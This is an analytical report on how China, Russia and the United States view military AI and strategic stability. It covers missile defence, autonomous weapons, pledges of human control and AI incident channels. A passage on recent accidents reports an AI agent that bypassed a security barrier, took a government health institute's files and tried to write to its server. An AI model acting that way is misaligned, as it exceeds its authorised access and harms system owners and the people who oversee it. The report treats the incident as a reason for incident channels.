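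In a joint statement, Russia and China call Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". Golden Dome is President Trump's planned system for defending the United States against all types of missile, partly with interceptors in orbit. The two governments say it abandons the principle that offensive and defensive weapons should be limited together. They also expect it to encourage "left-of-launch" attacks, which disable missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch. They say such attacks could be "non-kinetic", a term that would normally include cyberattacks and jamming.

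The statement also condemns American and allied plans for "deep precision strikes" and "kill chains". Modern militaries use AI to shorten kill chains, but the two governments mention AI in only one sentence, which calls for more cooperation on military AI, especially in the UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. They do not list AI among the threats to strategic stability.

Putin and Xi reaffirmed these positions in Beijing in May 2026. They did so only days after Xi had met Trump to steady relations with Washington, according to Amber Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability* in the South China Morning Post. The new statement has more on AI, but in a separate passage from the one on nuclear weapons. In the English translation on the website of the campaign group Friends of Socialist China, *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further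 Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, the two governments oppose the use of AI "as a geopolitical tool" by countries that want to keep a "hegemonic position". This is a complaint about exclusion and American dominance, which China also makes on its own.

Russia and China may have several reasons for not calling AI destabilising in these texts. Their diplomats have argued about missile defence for decades and may be repeating an established case. The two governments may also prefer to name things that inspectors can count. Most likely, both want military AI for themselves. The Arms Control Association points out that China and Russia have some missile defences but that neither has announced plans for a large national system, so they give up little by condemning Golden Dome. Condemning AI would be awkward because they have just promised to work together on it. The Asia Society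 finds it alarming that this cooperation is to include military uses, and reports that Moscow hopes to run its leading AI model on Chinese chips.

Russia's need for foreign chips also helps explain its complaints about dominance. In 2017 Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but added that a monopoly would be undesirable. Russia has since fallen far behind the United States and China. Putin might therefore worry as much about depending on other countries for AI as about any particular AI weapon.

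### Why Russia resists a treaty on autonomous weapons

Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons. Its diplomats argue that the existing laws of war are enough and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons. They want to keep discussions in the UN expert group, which works by consensus, so Russia can block any decision.

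Russia's opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons seems inconsistent with its listing of unmanned combat vehicles as a military risk, but a treaty might leave Russia worse off. It would restrict autonomous drones, which could be useful in Ukraine because they can keep operating when their radio links are jammed. It would do little about the missile defences and precision missiles that worry Russia more, since a person can choose a missile's target long before launch. Russia might also suspect the United States of secretly keeping the banned software, because the same drone can be autonomous or remotely controlled depending on its code.

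Russia may also not be very afraid of autonomous weapons and oppose a treaty mainly because it wants them. Its votes fit both explanations. In either case, Russia would probably ask for something in return for limiting military AI, most likely restrictions on missile defence. The 2025 joint statement says that efforts to prevent conflict must take account of "all the main factors affecting global strategic stability".

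Russia and China are also cautious about measures that only make a confrontation safer. In the same statement, they argue that preventing crises should take priority over trying to "manage" them, and that risk reduction cannot last while some nuclear powers encroach on others' core interests. An AI incident channel would not address their main complaints, though they could still find it useful.

### What American officials fear from China

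The U.S. Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) is a poor guide to American fears about AI because it mentions AI only once, as a way to improve arms production. According to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026), the 2022 strategy referred to technology in some form more than 70 times, and the new one only once. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, complains that the strategy leaves out technological competition with China.

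The omission probably reflects the strategy's purpose more than a lack of concern. The strategy gives priority to defending American territory, calls for allies to spend more, and takes a softer tone towards China while Trump negotiates with Xi. It also calls for wider communication with China's military to support strategic stability and avoid escalation. According to a summary by OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, the strategy describes a nuclear threat from Russia, along with submarine, cyber and space capabilities that Moscow could use against the United States.

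US intelligence agencies published their threat assessment two months later and gave AI its own section. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme of the assessment. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and say it aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. They also say AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent wars.

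Chinese AI in command and targeting worries Americans mainly because of Taiwan. If AI lets the PLA find and attack American ships before they can defend themselves, the United States might be unable to intervene in a war over the island. The PLA's procurement requests suggest that it wants this capability. It could be destabilising even if neither side intended to use nuclear weapons. American commanders would have a reason to destroy Chinese sensors and command posts at the start of a war, and Chinese leaders might fear that these attacks were also preparation for a strike on their nuclear forces.

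The United States and China therefore fear similar software for different reasons. Chinese experts worry that American AI will find China's missile launchers and submarines, while Americans worry that Chinese AI will find the US fleet. US intelligence agencies describe the American nuclear deterrent as secure and show no sign of sharing China's fear of losing the ability to retaliate. A ban on AI for finding targets would reassure both countries, but each would have to give up targeting software it badly wants.

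The American agencies describe the threat of cyberattack in the most detail. They call China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to government, private and critical infrastructure networks. They say China and Russia are both setting up hidden access to American networks so that they can disrupt those networks later. Such access can be destabilising in a crisis. The attacker loses it once the defender finds it, so an attacker that expects discovery soon has a reason to use it first. A defender that finds it may conclude that an attack is about to begin.

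However, the agencies think Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause only "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. They published this estimate in March 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview showed how quickly AI hacking was improving, so it may now be too low.

There is less official evidence that the United States fears China would use AI to make biological weapons. The agencies warn that synthetic biology, gene editing and related techniques could produce new biological threats, and they think China probably has chemical and biological capabilities that threaten American forces. But they do not mention AI when they discuss these weapons. Russia and China made a similar accusation against the United States and its allies in their 2025 joint statement, demanding that they stop military biological activities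 that threaten other countries.

The agencies write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". Xi has used similar language, which may have made it easier for him and Trump to agree that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But the assessment covers loss of control in much less detail than cyberattack, and it does not describe how it might happen or what a government should do about it.

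American officials recognise that their own weapons frighten rivals. The agencies write that China probably fears Golden Dome would make the United States more willing to take military action in a crisis. They also expect improvements to American satellites to create a "security dilemma" and encourage competitors to build new weapons. But in their section on AI, they treat American leadership as an advantage and China's progress as a challenge, without considering how China might view American progress.

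### *Red Lines* and the fear of copying

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report by a former State Department adviser on AI, gives the fullest recent version of the American case. It sorts the dangers of Chinese AI into three groups. The first is physical harm, through weapons, cyberattacks and possibly biological weapons. The second is control over information, through censorship, surveillance, propaganda and spying. The third is economic, because Chinese companies could dominate industries and make other countries dependent on them.

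Remler thinks these dangers could reach the United States if the Chinese government used AI directly, or if Chinese systems spread around the world without any instruction from Beijing. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot recall them if terrorists or hackers misuse them. Remler reports that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models.

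Much of this harms American interests without being destabilising. A developing country that depends on cheap Chinese software may lose some independence, but the United States is very unlikely to start a war over that. The military and cyber dangers fit the definition better, though economic rivalry could still lead both countries to race to develop AI.

Remler also argues that the worst risks come from China's political system, in which companies cannot refuse to help the state, and that China's AI safety rules are really a means of political control. If so, even a well-tested Chinese model would remain dangerous to the United States, and joint safety standards would help very little. But Remler accepts that any capable AI without adequate safeguards carries some of these risks. A model that obeys malicious instructions is also a danger to China, where hackers and separatists could use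 it. Chinese officials care a great deal about ideology, but their new rules for AI agents suggest that it is not their only concern.

Only Americans express a fear of having their models copied. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a cheaper model to give similar answers. Remler says Chinese developers do this with American models to copy their abilities at a fraction of the cost. This can weaken the case for restraint, because an American company with a year's lead may have less than a year to make its system safe before a rival catches up.

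But the argument also weakens the case for the United States to keep racing. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, a pause in releasing new ones would slow China too. If they can make the same progress on their own, stopping the copying will not preserve the American lead for long. Remler's report does not establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

Remler makes six recommendations, all for the United States and its allies. One is that the Department of Commerce publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each release of an advanced Chinese model. At the time, the department had published only three such assessments, and the US government had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence"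 and "create destabilizing effects". The small number of assessments and the lack of recent sanctions are some evidence that US officials were less frightened than their speeches suggested, though a shortage of qualified staff could also explain the slow response.

### AI that Americans have held back

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

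Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, so its concern was probably sincere, though it also gained publicity and the loss of sales was temporary. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The decision to restrict the earlier model was Anthropic's own, so it is weak evidence of what Washington feared, but the Chinese state security minister's essay shows that officials in Beijing were also worried about that model. Project Glasswing may not have reassured them much, since it gave a powerful hacking tool to organisations that an American company had chosen.

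There is more direct evidence of official concern about cryptography. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

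Encryption matters for strategic stability because nuclear command networks rely on it to keep an enemy from reading or forging messages. A government that doubted its encryption might doubt that its launch orders would get through, or that a warning was genuine. In March the intelligence agencies had discussed code-breaking mainly as a danger from future quantum computers. AI seems to have made it a more immediate concern, although the public does not know whether the new weaknesses affect any military network.

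The NSA's request is better evidence of fear than a warning about China would be, because the request would have slowed American research. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It may have feared that a rival would learn to exploit the weaknesses, or it may have wanted to exploit them itself, and a secret research team would serve either purpose.

A pause would also be hard to justify if other countries could make the same discoveries, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She says nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and favours careful disclosure without slowing the research. China and the United States both have an interest in replacing weak encryption, but until they do, each would also benefit from reading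 the other's messages.

### Fears the three states share

The following table lists fears that officials and specialists in each country have expressed, without judging whether those fears are justified. The fear of cyberattack is the best documented in all three countries. Russia and China both fear an American first strike, but it is mainly Chinese specialists who link that fear to AI.

| Fear | China | Russia | United States |
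|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the ability to retaliate | Strong; specialists link it to AI | Strong; official texts blame precision weapons and missile defence, not AI | None evident; officials call the deterrent secure |
| Cyberattack on command networks or infrastructure | Strong; the security minister and military researchers link it to AI | Implied by the conditions for nuclear use | Strong; officials name China and Russia |
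| A rival's AI in conventional command and targeting | Strong among military specialists | Implied by fear of drones and precision weapons | Strong among analysts, especially over Taiwan; official texts are less specific |
| Escalation or loss of human control | Xi, *Qiushi* and military researchers | Little evidence | Mentioned briefly by the intelligence agencies |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | A few scholars | Accuses the United States of dangerous biological work, without mentioning AI | Raised by Remler; official warnings concern biotechnology |
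| Foreign propaganda and political subversion | Strong; first on the security minister's list | General concern about "information security" | Raised by Remler; absent from the 2026 threat assessment, according to Defense One |
| Exclusion from advanced AI | Strong and frequent | Shared in the 2026 joint statement | None evident |
| Copying of its AI models | None evident | None evident | Strong among analysts |

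## The case for a rule of human control

Neither Washington nor Beijing will readily give up software that finds targets, but neither wants software to start a war. Supporters of a rule of human control therefore think rivals can agree that a person must make certain decisions, even if they cannot agree on which weapons to build.

A rule of human control has practical advantages over a limit on weapons. It does not require states to reveal where their launchers are, and it does not obviously favour whichever side leads in AI. It also requires leaders to keep a power they already want. Leaders who let software decide on nuclear war would give up their greatest authority. The Chinese Communist Party closely guards its command of China's armed forces.

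In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call military AI the most tractable AI issue between the United States and China, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. On other AI issues, the two governments compete for markets or distrust each other's motives. Remler also wrote *Red Lines*, which blames the worst dangers of Chinese AI on China's political system, so this case for talks does not depend on trusting Beijing.

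### What the two sides have published

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first endorsed the rule together in Lima in November 2024. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...", according to the White House account quoted by Lonergan. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point, so neither side can easily disown the agreement. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

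The readouts of September 2026 have less in common. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi urges both countries to "maintain human control over AI technologies". His wording covers civilian as well as military AI, but it is his own remark, not an agreed text. In the Chinese version of the readout, Trump replies only that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

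The White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Xinhua confirmed both, so the two governments jointly announced a promise to talk in September. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), again reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them.

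| Date | Wording | What it covers | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear use | Both governments |
| September 2026 | "human control over AI technologies" | All AI | China, as Xi's remark |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Talks only | Both governments |
| November 2026 | AI "always remains under human control" | All AI | China, as Xi's remark |
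| November 2026 | No "major military operation" without a human involved | Major military actions, nuclear or conventional | Bessent, for the United States |

AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the understanding in several ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a drone's choice of target. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, a human has to be involved before anyone launches a major operation, which would leave AI free to make decisions once the fighting had begun. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who only watches a screen can be involved without controlling the decision. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

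Bessent had an obvious reason to present the trip as a success, and may have turned Xi's general remark into something more specific. Or Xi may have agreed in private but preferred to publish something vaguer. The two governments could soon settle the question in the action plan they have agreed to draw up for what they call a relationship of "strategic stability", or in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December. If Bessent's rule appears in a text that China publishes, it will have the same standing as the Lima statement.

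### What a human decision leaves to software

A person can give the order while AI does almost everything that leads up to it. Suppose software in a warning centre screens data from satellites and radars and discards whatever it classifies as noise. It estimates how likely the remaining signals are to be missiles, ranks the enemy targets most worth hitting, and offers the president three responses, from which the president chooses one. This arrangement would comply with the Lima statement, although the president sees only what the software has selected.

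Qi Haotian stresses that AI is embedded at many points in the decision chain. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi argues that China and the United States have to manage "vast and complex systems" as well as a few AI tools.

The quality of the human check therefore matters as much as its existence. Suppose the software wrongly reports an attack five times over several decades, and officers decide each time whether the report is real. If they can examine the raw data, they might reject each false alarm with a probability of 99%, which leaves about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that at least one of the five reaches the president as a real attack. If they see only the software's summary and reject each false alarm with a probability of 80%, the chance is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

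An older American pledge covers more of this chain. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" would include much of a warning centre's work. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year.

China has accepted only the narrower wording. In September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting, it declined to endorse a summit declaration in Seoul that included the broader formula. China may have objected to that formula because it wants AI in its own early-warning system. But it could also have disliked other parts of the declaration, or that an American ally was hosting the summit.

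Chinese nuclear specialists fear that AI will help the United States find China's launchers and submarines, and even the broader formula would not address that fear. An American president could still personally order an attack on launchers that software had found, with people checking every step. The rule reduces the danger of unintended war, but it does little to stop a leader from ordering an attack because AI has made it look feasible.

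Sun Chenghao proposes breaking nuclear decisions into steps and looking for red lines at each one, which would make the rule more precise. Stokes and Remler want experts from both governments to work out what human control requires in practice. The experts might discuss whether officers must be able to see the raw data, or whether software may recommend a launch or only report what it has detected. A state could answer either question without disclosing where its weapons are, although a detailed answer could still help an enemy deceive the system.

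### More states and more weapons

Sun also suggests that China and the United States could encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the rule, then promote it together at the United Nations. A similar proposal in Breaking Defense (2025) also calls for Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify the rule.

Britain and France should be easy to persuade, since they have already promised human control. Russia is harder to persuade because of Perimeter, the system built to send launch orders if an attack has killed the leadership. Moscow might argue that a person still makes the decision, because someone has to switch the system on beforehand. If the other states accepted that argument, the rule would permit a machine to send the final order.

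Another difficulty with the UN route is that a government can evidently support human control in its own words and still reject a text drafted by other countries. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

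Sun also proposes extending the rule to non-nuclear systems that have a strong deterrent effect, but leaves the definition to Track II talks. Long-range conventional missiles and weapons that could blind early-warning satellites would be obvious candidates, because an attack with either might look like the start of a nuclear war. Missile defence would be harder to include, because its operators may have only minutes to stop an attack and will not want to approve every interceptor separately.

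Bessent's account extends the rule further in one respect, because a major military action could be conventional. But nobody has defined "major". The word might cover an invasion but not a cyberattack that closes a port for a week, and each government has a reason to call its own operations minor.

Supporters of the rule also disagree about how quickly to proceed. Stokes and Remler want the two governments to start discussing conventional weapons now, because AI has already helped to plan and target attacks in Ukraine and the Middle East. Sun thinks the governments should build on the principle they already share and not rush into "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". If Chinese officials are as cautious as Sun, detailed talks between the two militaries could take years to begin.

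### Autonomous weapons

Human control is especially hard to define for weapons that choose their own targets. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of its talks with Tsinghua, but it gives only the American experts' definitions.

The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once activated, but does not ban such weapons. According to Qi, their designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

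"Appropriate" is flexible enough that commanders can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to release a weapon, without approving each target. The directive also exempts some defensive systems from senior review if a person supervises them. This exemption is justified because approving each shot can be too slow. A sea-skimming missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers the last 25 kilometres to a ship in about 28 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only two in that time, too few to stop a salvo of eight.

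China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is much narrower than the American definition of an autonomous one. China set it out in a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, based on a list it had first proposed in 2018. An unacceptable weapon has all of these characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
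- It kills regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would prohibit very little. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. China was meanwhile working on weapons with varying degrees of autonomy. According to a Brookings paper (2020), these weapons grew out of China's existing strengths in uncrewed vehicles and missiles, though outsiders struggle to judge how advanced the weapons are.

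A hypothetical case shows how the definitions differ. An officer releases 50 drones with orders to destroy any armoured vehicle they find in an area over the next six hours. The officer can recall them by radio. Under the American directive, the drones are autonomous weapons that the military may use after the required reviews. Under the Chinese definition they are acceptable, because they attack only certain targets and the officer can stop them. Bessent's rule would probably allow them too, since a person launched the operation. A rule that required a person to approve each target would ban them.

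If the enemy jams the radio, the officer can no longer recall the drones. China's definition leaves unclear whether the drones would then become unacceptable, although resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for making them autonomous.

The UN talks have not resolved these differences. The expert group works under a treaty on conventional weapons, and Russia can block any of its decisions. In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for their review conference in November 2026. Most countries have used the General Assembly to show support for stronger rules, though its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023, when the Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons, 152 countries voted in favour and four, including Russia, voted against. The United States voted in favour and China abstained. Late in 2025 the United States joined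 Russia in opposing a similar resolution, which more than 150 countries supported.

Support from the major powers has also declined at the international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. The summits' declarations are not binding and cover planning and decision support as well as autonomous weapons. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit.

| Summit | Declaration | Countries endorsing it | United States | China |
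|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

China endorsed only the first and vaguest of these declarations. In 2023, the United States launched its own declaration, which calls for military AI to comply with international law and include safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. Stokes and Remler count 54 other countries that support it, but China and Russia are not among them.

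Trump and Xi expressed support for human control in the same year that both their governments declined to endorse a written declaration on military AI. The two governments may prefer a bilateral understanding because they can choose the words themselves. Less generously, they may prefer an oral one because it commits them to less. The voting record fits both explanations, but it makes a detailed multilateral rule on autonomous weapons look much less likely than a short bilateral one on nuclear weapons.

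### Whether an uncheckable promise has any value

Critics object that the promise requires little of the states that make it. A few months before the Lima meeting, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) pointed out that the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Beijing could therefore see the proposal as an attempt to coax it into a commitment while Washington offered nothing new in return. Xi agreed anyway, but there is no public evidence that China had to cancel any plan to comply.

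Outsiders also cannot check compliance. Lonergan notes that the 2026 arrangements contain no means of verification or enforcement, and the Lima statement had none either. An inspector in a command post might see an officer sitting at a console but be unable to tell whether the software would act if the officer did nothing. Engineers could also change that behaviour after the inspector left.

One reply is that a promise needs less checking when breaking it brings little benefit. Stokes and Remler acknowledge that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, including one on cybersecurity in 2015. That agreement prohibited stealing trade secrets for commercial gain. Such theft is profitable and hard to detect. By contrast, a Chinese leader who secretly let software launch nuclear weapons would gain little and would endanger China.

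This reply works well for nuclear weapons in peacetime. It is weaker for a leader who fears that an enemy will kill the whole chain of command, because automation might then be the only way to guarantee retaliation. It is weaker still for conventional forces, which can gain an advantage in every battle by reacting faster. Bessent's broader rule would therefore need verification more than the Lima statement does.

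Supporters also argue that after a public promise, a general who proposed an automatic launch system would have to explain why it did not break the president's word, and an engineer could cite the promise when asking for a human check. Directive 3000.09 shows how an armed force can turn a principle into reviews that officials have to carry out. Qi names Chinese position papers and diplomatic initiatives, but no equivalent directive. If China published one, it would be better evidence of Chinese intentions than another leaders' statement, because the PLA would have to spend time and money meeting its requirements.

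The promise could also give officials a reason to meet. Stokes and Remler want them to discuss what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if autonomous ships from the two countries collide. Answering these questions in advance could help each side tell an accident from an attack. Some Americans worry that an agreement would restrict the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler reply that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can defend that policy without accepting new restrictions. This reply may reassure Americans, but it also supports the critics' view that the United States would be giving up very little.

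So far the Lima statement has not produced the detailed talks its supporters hoped for. China raised AI in general terms when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but Stokes and Remler reported in May 2026 that no further discussions had followed. The change of president in Washington probably explains some of the delay. The two governments have since established an official dialogue, which will test the argument better if they use it to discuss what human control requires.

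Qi thinks the major powers should endorse even a principle that lacks "complete operational benchmarks", because it would give them a starting point. The risk is that they go no further, and commanders who can point to a person giving the final order may feel free to automate the warning and targeting systems that person depends on.

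## The case for warnings and incident channels before limits

Requiring human control does not stop an officer from mistaking a software fault for an attack. Some experts therefore think that, before setting limits on AI, rivals should agree on how to warn each other of accidents and how to ask whether an attack was deliberate.

Recent accidents have strengthened the case for warnings and incident channels. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data when a security barrier stopped it. The agent found another way in, took internal files from a government health institute and tried to write to the institute's server. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, in *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'Turning Point' for AI in China and the US?"), calls this the first time an AI had broken into a government system on its own. OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. Australia, an American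 ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but a Chinese ministry might have suspected one if the agent had broken into its systems instead.

The same programme relays a CNN report that American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship they believed was carrying nuclear material, until an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CCTV has an interest in making American military AI look reckless, but the story came from an American network.

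### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At a meeting in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold an official AI dialogue, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao calls the Geneva meeting a "cautious but meaningful step". Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office. Their different priorities for the talks probably slowed them down.

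In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi decided to restart the talks. The idea of an incident channel became more concrete on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, though Xinhua reported the AI talks under a separate headline, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026), he wanted it to cover runaway agents and non-state attackers.

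Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel after the Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and neither defines an incident or names the office that would take a call. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. That memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the separation could cause confusion if an AI incident hit a military network.

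A Chinese participant told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to CCTV, that the negotiators had run out of time in September and left the details for November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"), published by the account, lists what they still had to settle: which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that as far as he knew the channel was already running. Both statements could be true if officials had exchanged contact details but had not agreed on procedures.

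On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Its one sentence on AI risk reports Xi's call for better communication and coordination. Bessent's remarks the next day, as AsiaOne reported them, concerned human involvement in military decisions. Legal scholar Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI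 Dialogue: What Should It Discuss Next?"), published on 24 November by the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next round as set for that month. The known result of the dialogue is therefore an agreement to have a channel, with no published rules for using it.

### An agreement that restricts nobody

Lonergan argues that people should judge these arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not slow either country's AI development or change which country is ahead. A fair test is whether they make accidental escalation less likely.

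An incident channel is easier to agree on than a limit. Lonergan thinks both governments want the military advantages of AI but fear what it could do in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. A channel would reduce some of that danger without making them give up any of the advantages, as a limit would. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

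Such a measure is weak because a government can ignore it whenever it likes. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese account close to the state, proposes deadlines for reporting incidents and some consequence for missing them, which would turn a voluntary step into an obligation. But neither government has publicly offered to accept this.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took close to twelve hours to receive and decode one critical message from Khrushchev. Dong Ting, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963 and that it began working that August. Leaders first used it formally in the Six-Day War of 1967, then during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. The link settled no fundamental dispute, but Dong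 thinks it more than once gave leaders a few more hours before any irreversible step.

The most relevant use of the hotline came on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake. The United States was sending carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet forces in the area might have thought the Americans were entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

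The design of the hotline helped. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a bad translation or a careless remark. Operators sent test messages around the clock to find faults before a crisis. Soviet forces could also check Johnson's message by watching the aircraft. If the aircraft had turned towards Egypt, Kosygin would have known that the message was false.

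The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. In the 1960s Soviet and American warships followed each other closely and sometimes manoeuvred to force each other aside. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two navies agreed to stop particular acts, such as simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. They also promised advance notice of dangerous exercises on the high seas.

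Naval officers ran the agreement with little publicity. They exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review complaints. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. Both navies sailed all over the world, so a captain who behaved recklessly might soon be endangered by a reckless opponent.

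The agreement worked less well when a government caused an incident on purpose. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet government did not accept that the Americans had a right to sail through waters it claimed.

AI raises a problem that did not arise in either precedent. A warship flies a flag, and the captain of another ship can see where its guns are pointing. An AI agent that breaks into a network may be running on rented servers in a third country, using a model that anyone can download. Two governments may have to establish that the intruder is an AI agent before they can discuss whose it is.

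### A disrupted network, minute by minute

In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian writes that users of an AI incident channel should find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local or spreading, and whether someone has faked it, rather than try to "solve the crisis" or settle who is to blame. Qi suggests a short form with five items: the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who is responsible, any signs of spoofing (forged evidence that points to the wrong culprit), and what the sender has done to contain the problem.

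An invented incident shows how this might work. During a Chinese naval exercise east of Taiwan, the links between a fleet headquarters and its ships begin to fail. At first the officers cannot tell whether the cause is faulty equipment, jamming or a cyberattack. Within four minutes, engineers have found a program altering the tables that direct network traffic. When they block it, it tries another route, so they suspect an AI agent.

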